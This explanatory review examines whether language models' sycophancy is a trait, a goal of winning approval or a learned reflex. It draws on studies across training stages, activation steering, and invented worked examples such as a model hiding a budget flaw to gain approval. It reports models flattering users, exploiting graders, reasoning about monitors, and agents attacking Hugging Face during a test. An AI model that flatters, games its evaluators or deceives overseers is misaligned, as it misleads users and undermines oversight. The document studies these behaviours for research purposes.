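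Turner allows exceptions to his argument. A person who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be may have that thought reinforced, and so come to care more about reward. Turner considers this one possible path among many and expects reward to be at most a weak, secondary motive. He also restricts the argument to methods that adjust a model's choices directly, including the usual RLHF training.

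The main reply to Turner uses his own mechanism. His robot starts out knowing nothing about reward, but a language model has been trained on text about raters, exams and reinforcement learning before it receives its first score. If it reasons early in training about what a rater would like, and its answer scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning along with whatever else produced the answer. Turner said in his 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining. He has since accepted the point and considers reward-seeking models more likely than he did then, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

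Another reply, from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is that a patchwork of habits performs worse in a training environment for which the model has no suitable habit. If the model knows what would score well there, acting on that knowledge earns the reward, and training strengthens the general motive a little each time. Whether this matters depends on how varied the scoring is. If a developer uses only a few kinds, the model might never face a task that its habits couldn't handle, because one habit for each kind would be enough.

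The dispute extends beyond language models. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, credits gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. By Turner's argument, a language model trained on approval need not want approval, but the replies give reasons why it might. The strongest reason depends on whether reasoning about the evaluator appears early in training and grows with the scores it earns, which researchers can look for.

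## Telling a trait, a goal and a learned reflex apart

Turner's rubbish-collecting robot acts out of habit, without a wish for reward or a sociable character. A language model's flattery could be a learned reflex of the same kind.

The blogger nostalgebraist separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong essay from August 2026. The difference is how a behaviour responds to new evidence in a conversation. A reflex continues even when the evidence shows that it no longer serves its purpose, whereas a model pursuing reward changes its behaviour to keep serving that purpose. Suppose a user remarks that compliments make her suspicious. A model that compliments her by reflex will continue, but one that does it to win her over will stop and try something that works on suspicious people.

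He also mentions two rougher signs of a goal. One is reasoning, which a model usually needs to adapt to evidence but not to repeat a fixed behaviour. The other is planning, since pursuing a goal may take several steps, while a reflex is only the next thing the model does. Reasoning is hard to observe because a network can do much of it without writing any of it down, whereas anyone can change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes.

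### Habits that outlive their purpose

His main example is the prose of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has stock phrases and mannerisms that many users dislike. He suspects that a few verbal shortcuts were enough to get high scores from an automated grader. Because the same shortcuts worked in every kind of task, the model didn't have to work out what the grader would reward in each case. When a user objects to a mannerism, Fable can agree that it fails with this user and explain why, adding accurate details that the user hadn't mentioned, but then it uses the mannerism again.

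A model that pursued a goal flexibly might instead reason that it was supposed to convince the user of its virtue, that this user distrusts displays of virtue, and that it should therefore try another approach. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic or OpenAI could train a model like that without any advance in general capability, and he is relieved that they haven't.

In an earlier comment he described a similar gap in programming. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept repeating the same code instead of putting it in one shared routine. They wrote the shared routine when he told them to, and after a small hint they could diagnose the problem better than he could. He guesses that their training tasks ended before the repeated code could cause them problems. By the same reasoning, a model could explain sycophancy well and still overpraise the meal-subscription plan.

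These are one programmer's observations, and the prose example leaves another explanation open. A model that keeps a mannerism despite the user's annoyance isn't pursuing her approval, but it could still be pursuing the grader's if it expects the grader to reward the mannerism regardless of her feelings. nostalgebraist comes close to this point in a footnote. He reasons that a grader asked to assess user satisfaction would notice an unhappy user, and that a model trained against such a grader would have learned this. The real grader therefore probably checks only for the mannerism, which whoever wrote its instructions assumed users would like. To show that the habit is a reflex, someone would have to convince the model that the grader had stopped rewarding it and find that the habit persisted.

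A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a web summary of research by Højmark and colleagues, points out a related experiment by Anthropic. Its researchers suppressed the model's activation patterns that represent the presence of a grader, and some of the habits that graders encourage became rarer. Those habits may therefore be at least partly connected to an idea of the grader. nostalgebraist offers a less interesting explanation, that the model has read about chatbots that play up to foolish graders and associates the mannerisms with them.

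He also argues that training produces a reflex when a fixed phrase can satisfy the grader, and pursuit when the task is hard enough that the obvious trick fails and the model has to learn to adapt by trying another. His example of pursuit is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The attack could not have been done with one memorised trick.

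A commenter on the essay sees a problem with this. If stock phrases fully satisfied the graders of conversation, models would hardly bother with the substance of a question. Models do address the substance, so the graders must reward more than phrases, and there must be higher scores still to gain. The commenter isn't sure why, then, models don't try to trick those graders as aggressively as they sometimes attack a programming test. One possibility is that models can't yet trick them well enough to gain anything, in which case the reflexes would be evidence of the models' limits, not their goals.

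### The business plan in numbers

An invented calculation shows why ordinary training data cannot tell a trait, a goal and a learned reflex apart. In the earlier example of the woman with the meal-subscription plan, suppose the model can either praise the plan or criticise it, and that its belief about the evaluator is correct. Under belief A, it expects the evaluator to approve of praise with probability 0.7 and of criticism with probability 0.4. Under belief B, it expects 0.3 for praise and 0.8 for criticism.

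A model with a people-pleasing trait praises the plan 80% of the time under both beliefs, because the woman is equally excited in both cases. A model with an approval goal takes the better act, which is praise under A and criticism under B. The trait model's expected approval is then:

under A: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

under B: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

The goal model's average approval is 0.70 under A and 0.80 under B. If all the training happened under A, the two models would differ by only 0.06, so the scores would hardly favour one over the other. A developer would need nearly a thousand scored replies from each model to detect that difference (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap). Under B, about twenty from each would be enough. A trait model that praised every plan would score exactly the same as the goal model under A.

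The quantity that does separate them is belief sensitivity, the change in behaviour when only the model's belief about the evaluator changes:

belief sensitivity = P(praise | belief A) − P(praise | belief B)

| Model | Praise under A | Praise under B | Approval under A | Approval under B | Belief sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
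| Equal mixture | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The mixture, a model that acts on the trait in half its conversations and on the goal in the other half, has a belief sensitivity of 0.5. A model with only an approval goal could have the same sensitivity if it usually, but not always, chose the act that wins more approval, for example by praising 70% of the time under A and 20% under B. Widening the gap in approval between praise and criticism would tell the two apart. The imperfect chooser would pick the better act more often and its belief sensitivity would rise towards 1, while the mixture would stay at 0.5.

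A belief sensitivity of zero also needs careful interpretation. Traits and learned reflexes both score zero, so the measure cannot distinguish them. A model that wants the user's approval may score zero too, if the test changes only what it believes about a grader.

A high score can mislead in the other direction, because a model that only wanted to help might treat the evaluator's preference as a clue to what the user needs and change its answer for the user's sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore use further training to make models believe that the grader's preference conflicts with the user's or the developer's. They don't state these beliefs in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that such problems arise because identifying a model's motive requires knowing what it would have done in other circumstances.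 Researchers can either create those circumstances and observe the model, or look inside the network for a rule that makes its behaviour depend on oversight.

Suppose the model can also doctor the budget to hide the missing delivery cost, and the evaluator would then approve with probability 0.9 under both beliefs, since an evaluator who likes praise sees a healthy budget and one who looks for flaws finds none. The trait model still gives praise 80% of the time. The goal model hides the missing cost under both A and B.

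Its belief sensitivity, measured by praise, has dropped from 1 to 0, the same as the trait model's. Anyone who measured only how praise responds to beliefs would wrongly conclude that the more dangerous model does not have approval as a goal. Comparing the model with access to the file to the model without it reveals the goal. If the evaluator misses the edit, training with file access also strongly favours the goal, with an approval of 0.90 compared with the trait's 0.64 under A.

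### Five changes

The same reasoning applies to other changes in the model's circumstances. The table assumes that each account is a pure case and that the model knows about the change.

| What changes | People-pleasing trait | Approval goal | Learned reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator comes to prefer candour | Praise continues until training alters the disposition | Criticism begins at once | Praise continues until training removes the habit |
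| Nobody evaluates the reply | Praise continues, because the user is still excited | Praise has no purpose, and the reply depends on whatever else moves the model | Praise continues |
| A delivery firm pays for favourable mentions | No change, unless the firm's representative joins the conversation | The model favours the firm if the payment brings the approval it wants | No change |
| The model gains the ability to edit the budget | It may tidy the spreadsheet but has no reason to hide the flaw | It hides the flaw if it expects more approval that way | No change |
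| The user asks for candour | Some criticism, probably softened | Criticism if the model expects her to rate it higher, otherwise praise that sounds candid | Praise continues, perhaps after a promise to be blunt |

Good conduct in the row with no evaluator is weak evidence against an approval goal, even though an approval-seeker there has nobody to please. Alex Meinke, a researcher who has written about reward-seeking, explains that a reward-seeker outside its training conditions might ask what a good reward model would reward if one existed there, and behave perfectly well. It might also behave very badly, if it had been playing along in training. Continued flattery is better evidence against an approval goal, because a model that asked itself what a good evaluator would want should not decide to flatter.

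Offering a model money from an outsider, such as a delivery firm that wants to be recommended, tests whose approval the model seeks. If it seeks the user's approval, the money is worth nothing to it unless it can spend the money on something the user likes. If it seeks approval from whoever scores the conversation, and the firm does the scoring, it will recommend the firm. A people-pleaser would recommend the firm only if someone from the firm were present to please.

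The trait and the reflex predict mostly the same behaviour, and asking for candour only partly separates them. An agreeable person who is asked to be blunt is pulled both ways, because criticism would give the user what she asked for and withholding it would spare her feelings. A better test changes the social cue but keeps the task the same. The user could submit the same plan in a flat tone and mention that her brother wrote it and she thinks poorly of it. A people-pleaser would tend to agree with her, while a model with a reflex for praising plans would praise it anyway and might contradict her in doing so.

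### Where the categories blur

One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay doubts that "reflex" is a stable category. With slightly more varied training, the reflexes become slightly more sophisticated and respond to more features of the situation. This reminds the commenter of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Eliminate the Middletoad* and the idea that brains, too, consist of simple reflexes. A biologist can at least try to separate a toad's inborn reactions from its learned ones, whereas everything in a language model comes from the same kind of training. The commenter suspects that calling a behaviour "reflexive" may end up meaning only that people can understand and control it for now.

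The worry that learned reflexes could come to resemble a goal is serious, because the steps are easy to imagine. A model might begin by praising every plan. More varied training could teach it to praise plans unless the user sounds irritated, then to praise the part of a plan that each kind of user is proudest of, and then to leave out costs when users dislike arithmetic. None of these steps introduces a goal, but by the end the model adapts to users much as a model with the goal of winning approval would.

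A discussion in *ricraz's Shortform* illustrates the transition from habit to planning with a baby who has learned to grab juice when it is in front of him. Once he has a rough picture of the room, he may happen to turn round and find juice that was out of sight, and training then strengthens the turning as well. Enough steps like this produce something that looks like planning to get juice. A sceptical remark in the same discussion is that this account only moves the unexplained step inside the head, since everyone already expected a crude bundle of habits at the start and a capable planner at the end, and nobody has explained how one becomes the other.

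*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that score well without it, rather than growing gradually. In the model, if the training tasks are varied enough, this reasoning wins out even when it is very rare at first. The model can show that such a shift is possible, but not how far any real system has shifted.

The distinction still holds if it is about what a model chooses, whatever mechanism produces the choices. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defined a reward optimiser this way, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He allowed that such an agent might not explicitly represent reward or search for ways to get it. By that standard, a model with a complex enough set of reflexes could have an approval goal. The practical question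 is then how far its behaviour keeps tracking approval as circumstances move away from training, which can be a matter of degree. The commenter's sophisticated reflexes should work on many kinds of user but fail when the model gains a way to win approval that nothing in training resembled, such as access to the budget file. The fourth row of the table therefore deserves more weight than the first, because a model could learn by rote to adjust to evaluators' tastes if its training varied them often enough.

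The other objection is that a character may want approval. On the persona selection theory of Marks and colleagues, training could settle on an assistant who is like an ambitious courtier, with a wish to be liked as part of his character. For the purpose of prediction, that wish is a goal, because the courtier would criticise the plan if he learned that his patron enjoyed criticism, and his belief sensitivity would be near 1.

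It still matters whether the goal belongs to a character or to the network apart from any character. A character's goal comes with the rest of that character, so the courtier might flatter without limit but refuse to forge a budget because forgery would disgust him. He might also disappear if the developer gave the assistant a different persona. A goal that training had built into the network apart from any character would not be limited by the courtier's scruples and would persist under the new persona. The numbers in the example can't distinguish these cases, because both models would choose the same act until the choice involved something the courtier would refuse to do.

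### Bronson Schoen's reply

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on the belief experiments, called the essay's thesis empirically wrong and said the evidence against it was growing across models. He asked what could convince nostalgebraist that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

nostalgebraist answered that he was already convinced, and that his essay cites those experiments twice. His argument was that the faults users meet in everyday work are mostly reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks as though somebody will grade it. Schoen replied that this was a far weaker claim than the impression the essay gives. He also objected to how much weight it places on one person's experience, since in his view most people who use models for programming do see them exploit flaws in the scoring fairly regularly. nostalgebraist found that plausible and consistent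 with his argument, because people set their tasks in different ways.

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagreed more deeply about what counts as evidence that a model is pursuing a goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had reported on OpenAI's alignment site that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned increasingly about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen over the course of some of their capability training. They call this "metagaming" and define it as reasoning about oversight that lies outside the story of the task. nostalgebraist objects that a model has only the text and cannot know where its author meant the story to stop. Two people might write nearly identical programming problems when only one of them wants the model to think about how the result will be judged. On this view, a model that considers the grader may only be trying to find out what a good answer is.

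Schoen accepted that the concept was loose and that the transcript chosen for the essay had needed more explanation. He defended the concept with clearer cases, in which a model given an ordinary task reasoned that it shouldn't cheat because something might be monitoring its actions. He also said that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, and that the written reasoning didn't directly show why a model had misbehaved. That last point supports changing a model's beliefs and testing how it behaves, instead of reading its transcripts. A model may mention a grader but act for some other reason, or aim at a grader it never mentions.

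nostalgebraist apologised for a passage he had written in a mean tone, and later said he did not want to continue the discussion. Schoen had complained that the essay made it hard to say what result would change its author's mind.

A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* offers a testable alternative to nostalgebraist's view. In the commenter's account, capability training seems to create a general drive towards reward and towards appearing good. Safety training undoes or at least masks this drive, and more capability training probably brings it back. If this is right, the irritating habits all come from a single motive and should change together when the model's beliefs about graders change. If nostalgebraist is right, each habit should persist or disappear separately, and a model should keep using its favourite phrase even when it has just learned that graders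 now punish it.

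## When in training people-pleasing appears

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both work by imitation, and reward enters only in the reinforcement learning that follows. If a model already flattered people before that stage, it can't have started doing so to earn reward. Researchers can find out when sycophancy first appears by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saved after each stage. Reward may still strengthen a tendency that imitation began, or change what drives it, so that a model that first flattered people by imitation later does so for reward.

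### The first measurements

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations*, had users introduce themselves and state their views, then asked models to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. These questions have no correct answer, so a model that ignored the user would match the user's view about half the time. Larger models, with up to 52 billion weights, matched it more often. Models echoed the user even without reinforcement learning, which made little difference. Perez and colleagues found this unsurprising, since online discussions often bring together people who agree. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that RLHF neither added nor removed the agreement.

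In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in the company's PaLM models, using the same three sets of questions. Going from 8 to 62 billion weights raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going on to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, with no reward involved, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues suspect that the examples didn't teach the models to tell a user's opinions from the user's instructions. If so, some of the apparent eagerness to please comes from misunderstanding what the user is asking for.

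They also tested the instruction-tuned models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected these nearly every time. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to agree. A short extra round of fine-tuning, on examples where a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, largely stopped the larger models from doing this, even though the examples contained no mathematics. It also lowered agreement with the user on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. Training on examples alone can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy.

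To study what raters reward, Anthropic researchers in 2023 had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's comparison data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

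The reward model for Claude 2 had similarly mixed preferences. In a test on 266 popular misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on arguments to how much the user liked them, and increasingly repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes about poems and adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning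 began. The researchers inferred that pretraining and fine-tuning had probably contributed, and that the reward model did not penalise sycophancy strongly enough to remove it.

### The argument from base models

nostalgebraist reads these early studies as evidence that large base models were already sycophantic and that reinforcement learning added little. His own tests complicate the first half of this. According to Yao and colleagues, he put Perez's questions about language research to OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy, while the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Some of those had undergone reinforcement learning and others only supervised fine-tuning, and earlier fine-tuned models had not been sycophantic. He concluded that the choice of training examples mattered more than the training method.

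The argument from base models is weaker for recent ones, because text collected after about late 2023 includes many conversations with ChatGPT. If RLHF made ChatGPT flattering, a new base model would learn from those conversations that chatbots flatter, and would flatter whenever a prompt cast it as one. Its flattery would then originate in the reward used to train ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning on the new model might add little sycophancy, because the base model would already agree about as often as the reward favours.

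This reply can't explain the results for PaLM or for the models Perez and colleagues tested, because those models came before ChatGPT's release. It does weaken any conclusion drawn from a base model of 2025 or 2026. Developers may also have trained much harder on users' ratings since the early studies. If so, a small effect of reinforcement learning in 2022 is weak evidence about current practice.

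### How optimisation enlarges a tendency

A mathematical analysis shows when training on preferences should increase agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard training objective, a high average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of every reply by a factor that depends on its score r:

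new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k·r)

Here k is the strength of the optimisation, the inverse of the weight β that developers put on the drift penalty. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects her. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(k·r)) / Z

where the covariance (Cov) measures how far agreement and high scores go together among the starting model's replies, and Z is the average of e^(k·r) over those replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have the higher average value of e^(k·r). Under weak optimisation this reduces to a simpler condition, that agreeing replies have the higher average score. Under strong optimisation a few replies with extreme scores can reverse the result.

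Suppose the woman with the meal-subscription plan asks the model to confirm that the plan is profitable, and every reply that agrees scores one point higher than every reply that corrects her. The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formula.

| Agreement before training | After, k = 1 | After, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a given prompt, reward can only amplify a tendency the model already has, so a model that is sure of its answer whatever the user believes will hardly change. In real training, though, a model that learns to agree with users on one prompt may also start agreeing with them on others.

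The difference in scores comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues take the raters' probability p of choosing agreement in each pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, convert it into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and average the results over all pairings. If the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies score higher on average if and only if this average is positive. A preference for agreement in most pairings isn't enough. If raters chose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten and only 5% of the time in the last, the average would be about −0.11, and correcting replies would score higher. When the formula fits badly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

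To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of several factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a fine-tuned model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned one, even though the reward favoured correction on most questions.

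The same analysis yields a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty just large enough to cancel the advantage from the score of each agreeing reply. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents agreement from rising, but they haven't trained a model with it, and the method would need a reliable way to detect agreement.

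### Stage by stage in open models

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow one model through its whole training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) runs three tests on each of three families of small models whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under a series of rebuttals, the second uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and the third measures how much a model validates people and avoids direct guidance when they ask for advice. The table gives the scores in per cent.

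| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
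| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Every fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as its family did after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy comes from pretraining and fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

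The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages on the opinion test, where a score of 50 is neutral. After fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had only about two thirds of its final excess agreement, measured as points above 50. Its largest rise, 11.7 points, came during outcome-based reinforcement learning. That stage rewards checked results and doesn't obviously reward sharing a user's politics, so the rise may be a side effect, perhaps of learning to follow every cue in a prompt more closely. A rise that large appeared in only one model family.

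Some base models produced garbled replies on the advice test, so Yang and colleagues recalculated those models' scores without the garbled replies. They also measured how sycophantic the training data was, using a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophancy. By this measure, examples from fine-tuning and preference training were about equally sycophantic on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the most sycophantic datasets all came from fine-tuning. The number of examples is a rough guide to influence, because the two stages change the weights in different ways. In all three model families, the replies that preference training favoured were more sycophantic than those it rejected, so this stage did push the models towards sycophancy.

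Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models from the leading companies wrote a large share of the fine-tuning examples. Those models had already been through preference training, so the fine-tuned checkpoints could have picked up raters' tastes by imitating the examples, just as pretrained models could pick them up from chatbot text.

Yao and colleagues found that the answer also depends on what a test counts as sycophancy. They ran 13 checkpoints from five families, mostly of 7 to 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option. The lead of the model's own answer over another option is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A user's claim reduces the lead by some amount, which they call the push, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if

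push ≥ lead

If a model gives its own answer a 90% chance and the user's answer 5%, its lead (the natural log of the ratio) is about 2.9, and a push of 2 toward the user's answer won't make it switch. The same push will make it switch if the chances are 50% and 25%, because the lead is then only 0.7. Fine-tuning and preference training together made the lead between two and twenty times as large, so the finished models often switched less than their base models while giving the user's claim just as much weight. A falling rate of sycophancy can therefore mean only that the model has become more confident in its answers.

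When the prompt included the claim along with the question, every base model already gave it weight, and more weight when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The finished models ranked the sources in almost the same way, agreeing with their base models in 196 of 200 comparisons. But mentioning an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Much of a base model's apparent deference therefore does not require a social cue.

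The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, even though Yao and colleagues had put them in the same chat format as the finished models. The finished models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user proposed another answer instead, OLMo-2 gave up every one of its firmest answers. This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo-2.

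Yao and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement in the literature, since Perez and Wei measured whether models agreed with a claim in the prompt, while others measured whether they gave way in conversation. It may also explain why base models did so badly on the rebuttal test. Those rebuttals included justifications and citations, which a model that treats claims as evidence would be expected to follow, whereas "Are you sure?" offers no evidence. One of the two studies took its answers from free text and the other from a single letter, so the comparison is uncertain.

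### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how much people-pleasing later training can add. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its pre-release tests had not included one for sycophancy, and the results of the tests it did run had generally looked good.

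Each GPT‑4o update involves new post-training, so the sycophantic version and the one before it probably shared their pretraining. If so, the difference came from later stages. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings is an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described adjustments to the model's default personality and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

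People tend to reward affirmation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), a study of 11 models and about 2,400 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants trusted and preferred models that took their side, although talking to such a model made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because she may hold the mistaken belief that the reply affirms. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way, whereas a contractor rating someone else's conversation has less reason to defend its premises. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing two models that differ only in who rated the replies.

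### Timing and the three accounts

The early appearance of sycophancy fits a people-pleasing trait well, because a model can learn an agreeable character from text. The best evidence for the trait is that validation on the advice test jumped after fine-tuning, since comforting someone is a response to a social cue. The base models' deference to claims in a prompt is weaker evidence, because merely mentioning a claim could produce much of that deference.

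Measuring sycophancy at each training stage can't easily rule out an approval goal. A model that has had no reward training can't have learned from its own scores to want high ones, but it may have learned to play a character who wants to be liked, since pretraining text contains many such characters. Reward training could also change the cause of sycophancy. If a model gradually shifted from praising people out of a warm disposition to praising them because it was thinking about the evaluator, the total amount of praise might hardly change, and a table of scores by stage would miss the shift.

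This report counts a behaviour as a learned reflex only if it has a history of reward. That rules out the agreement seen in base models and the tendency to give in that Yao and colleagues found straight after fine-tuning. Giving in at that stage still resembles a reflex, because the model gives up its firmest answers as readily as its least firm ones. Reward could later turn the same behaviour into a learned reflex. The increases during OLMo-2's preference training and in GPT-4o are compatible with this, but also with a stronger trait or a new goal.

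None of these studies measured belief sensitivity. Measuring it at each checkpoint would show whether reward had turned a disposition into something closer to a goal, even if the model praised no more often than before.

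## Finding and steering a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues used a direction in each model's activations to estimate how sycophantic their training data was. Researchers find such a direction by comparing a model's activations when it flatters with its activations when it doesn't. Adding the direction to the activations tends to make the model flatter more, and subtracting it tends to make it flatter less, without changing the weights.

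### The difference of means

The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect questions that leave room for flattery, such as requests for an opinion on a business plan.
2. Have the model answer them under a system prompt that asks for flattery, and again under one that asks for candour.
3. Record the activations at one layer while the model writes, and average them over the tokens of each reply.
4. Average the results over all the flattering replies, and separately over all the candid ones.
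5. Subtract the candid average from the flattering average. The difference is the steering direction, v.

Subtraction cancels what the two sets of replies share, such as a business topic, and averaging smooths out quirks of individual replies. Anything that differs consistently between the sets remains in v, so if the flattering replies were also longer, v would partly represent length.

To steer the model, researchers change the activation h at the chosen layer each time the model processes a token:

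h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from flattery. Later layers then process the altered activation as usual.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three flattering replies have the activations (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three candid replies have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so v is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Now the woman with the meal-subscription plan asks for an opinion, without a special system prompt, and the model's activation is (4, 2). Its projection, the distance it lies along the direction, is

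(h · v) / |v| = (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 4

Projections average 2.8 for candid replies and 7.8 for flattering ones, so this activation is closer to the candid average. Steering changes the activation as follows.

| α | Activation after steering | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (3.4, 1.2) | 3.0 |
| 0 | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | (5.5, 4) | 6.5 |
| 4 | (16, 18) | 24.0 |

With α at 0.5, the activation moves most of the way to the flattering average. With α at 4, it ends up about three times as far along the direction as a typical flattering reply. Activations that far out were rare in training, so the later layers are likely to produce incoherent text.

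For a given α, the push is the same size wherever the activation starts. With α at 0.5, an activation already at 7.8 would move to 10.3, although it needed no push. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation, because the same α can produce different amounts of a behaviour in different conversations.

Values of α also aren't comparable across models, because activations are much longer in some than in others. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) chose a strength of 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B but only 200 for Qwen 3 32B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by expressing steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length.

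### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions instead of system prompts. They wrote out each question twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. The two versions differed only in that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancelled out nearly everything except the choice. The sycophancy questions came from Perez and colleagues' question sets on politics and language research.

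Steering worked best at about layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added and warned about sugar and fat with the vector subtracted. GPT-4 rated the model's replies to 50 open questions for sycophancy on a scale up to 10. The average was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted. Steering therefore changed the score in both directions, but the average was low even with the vector added.

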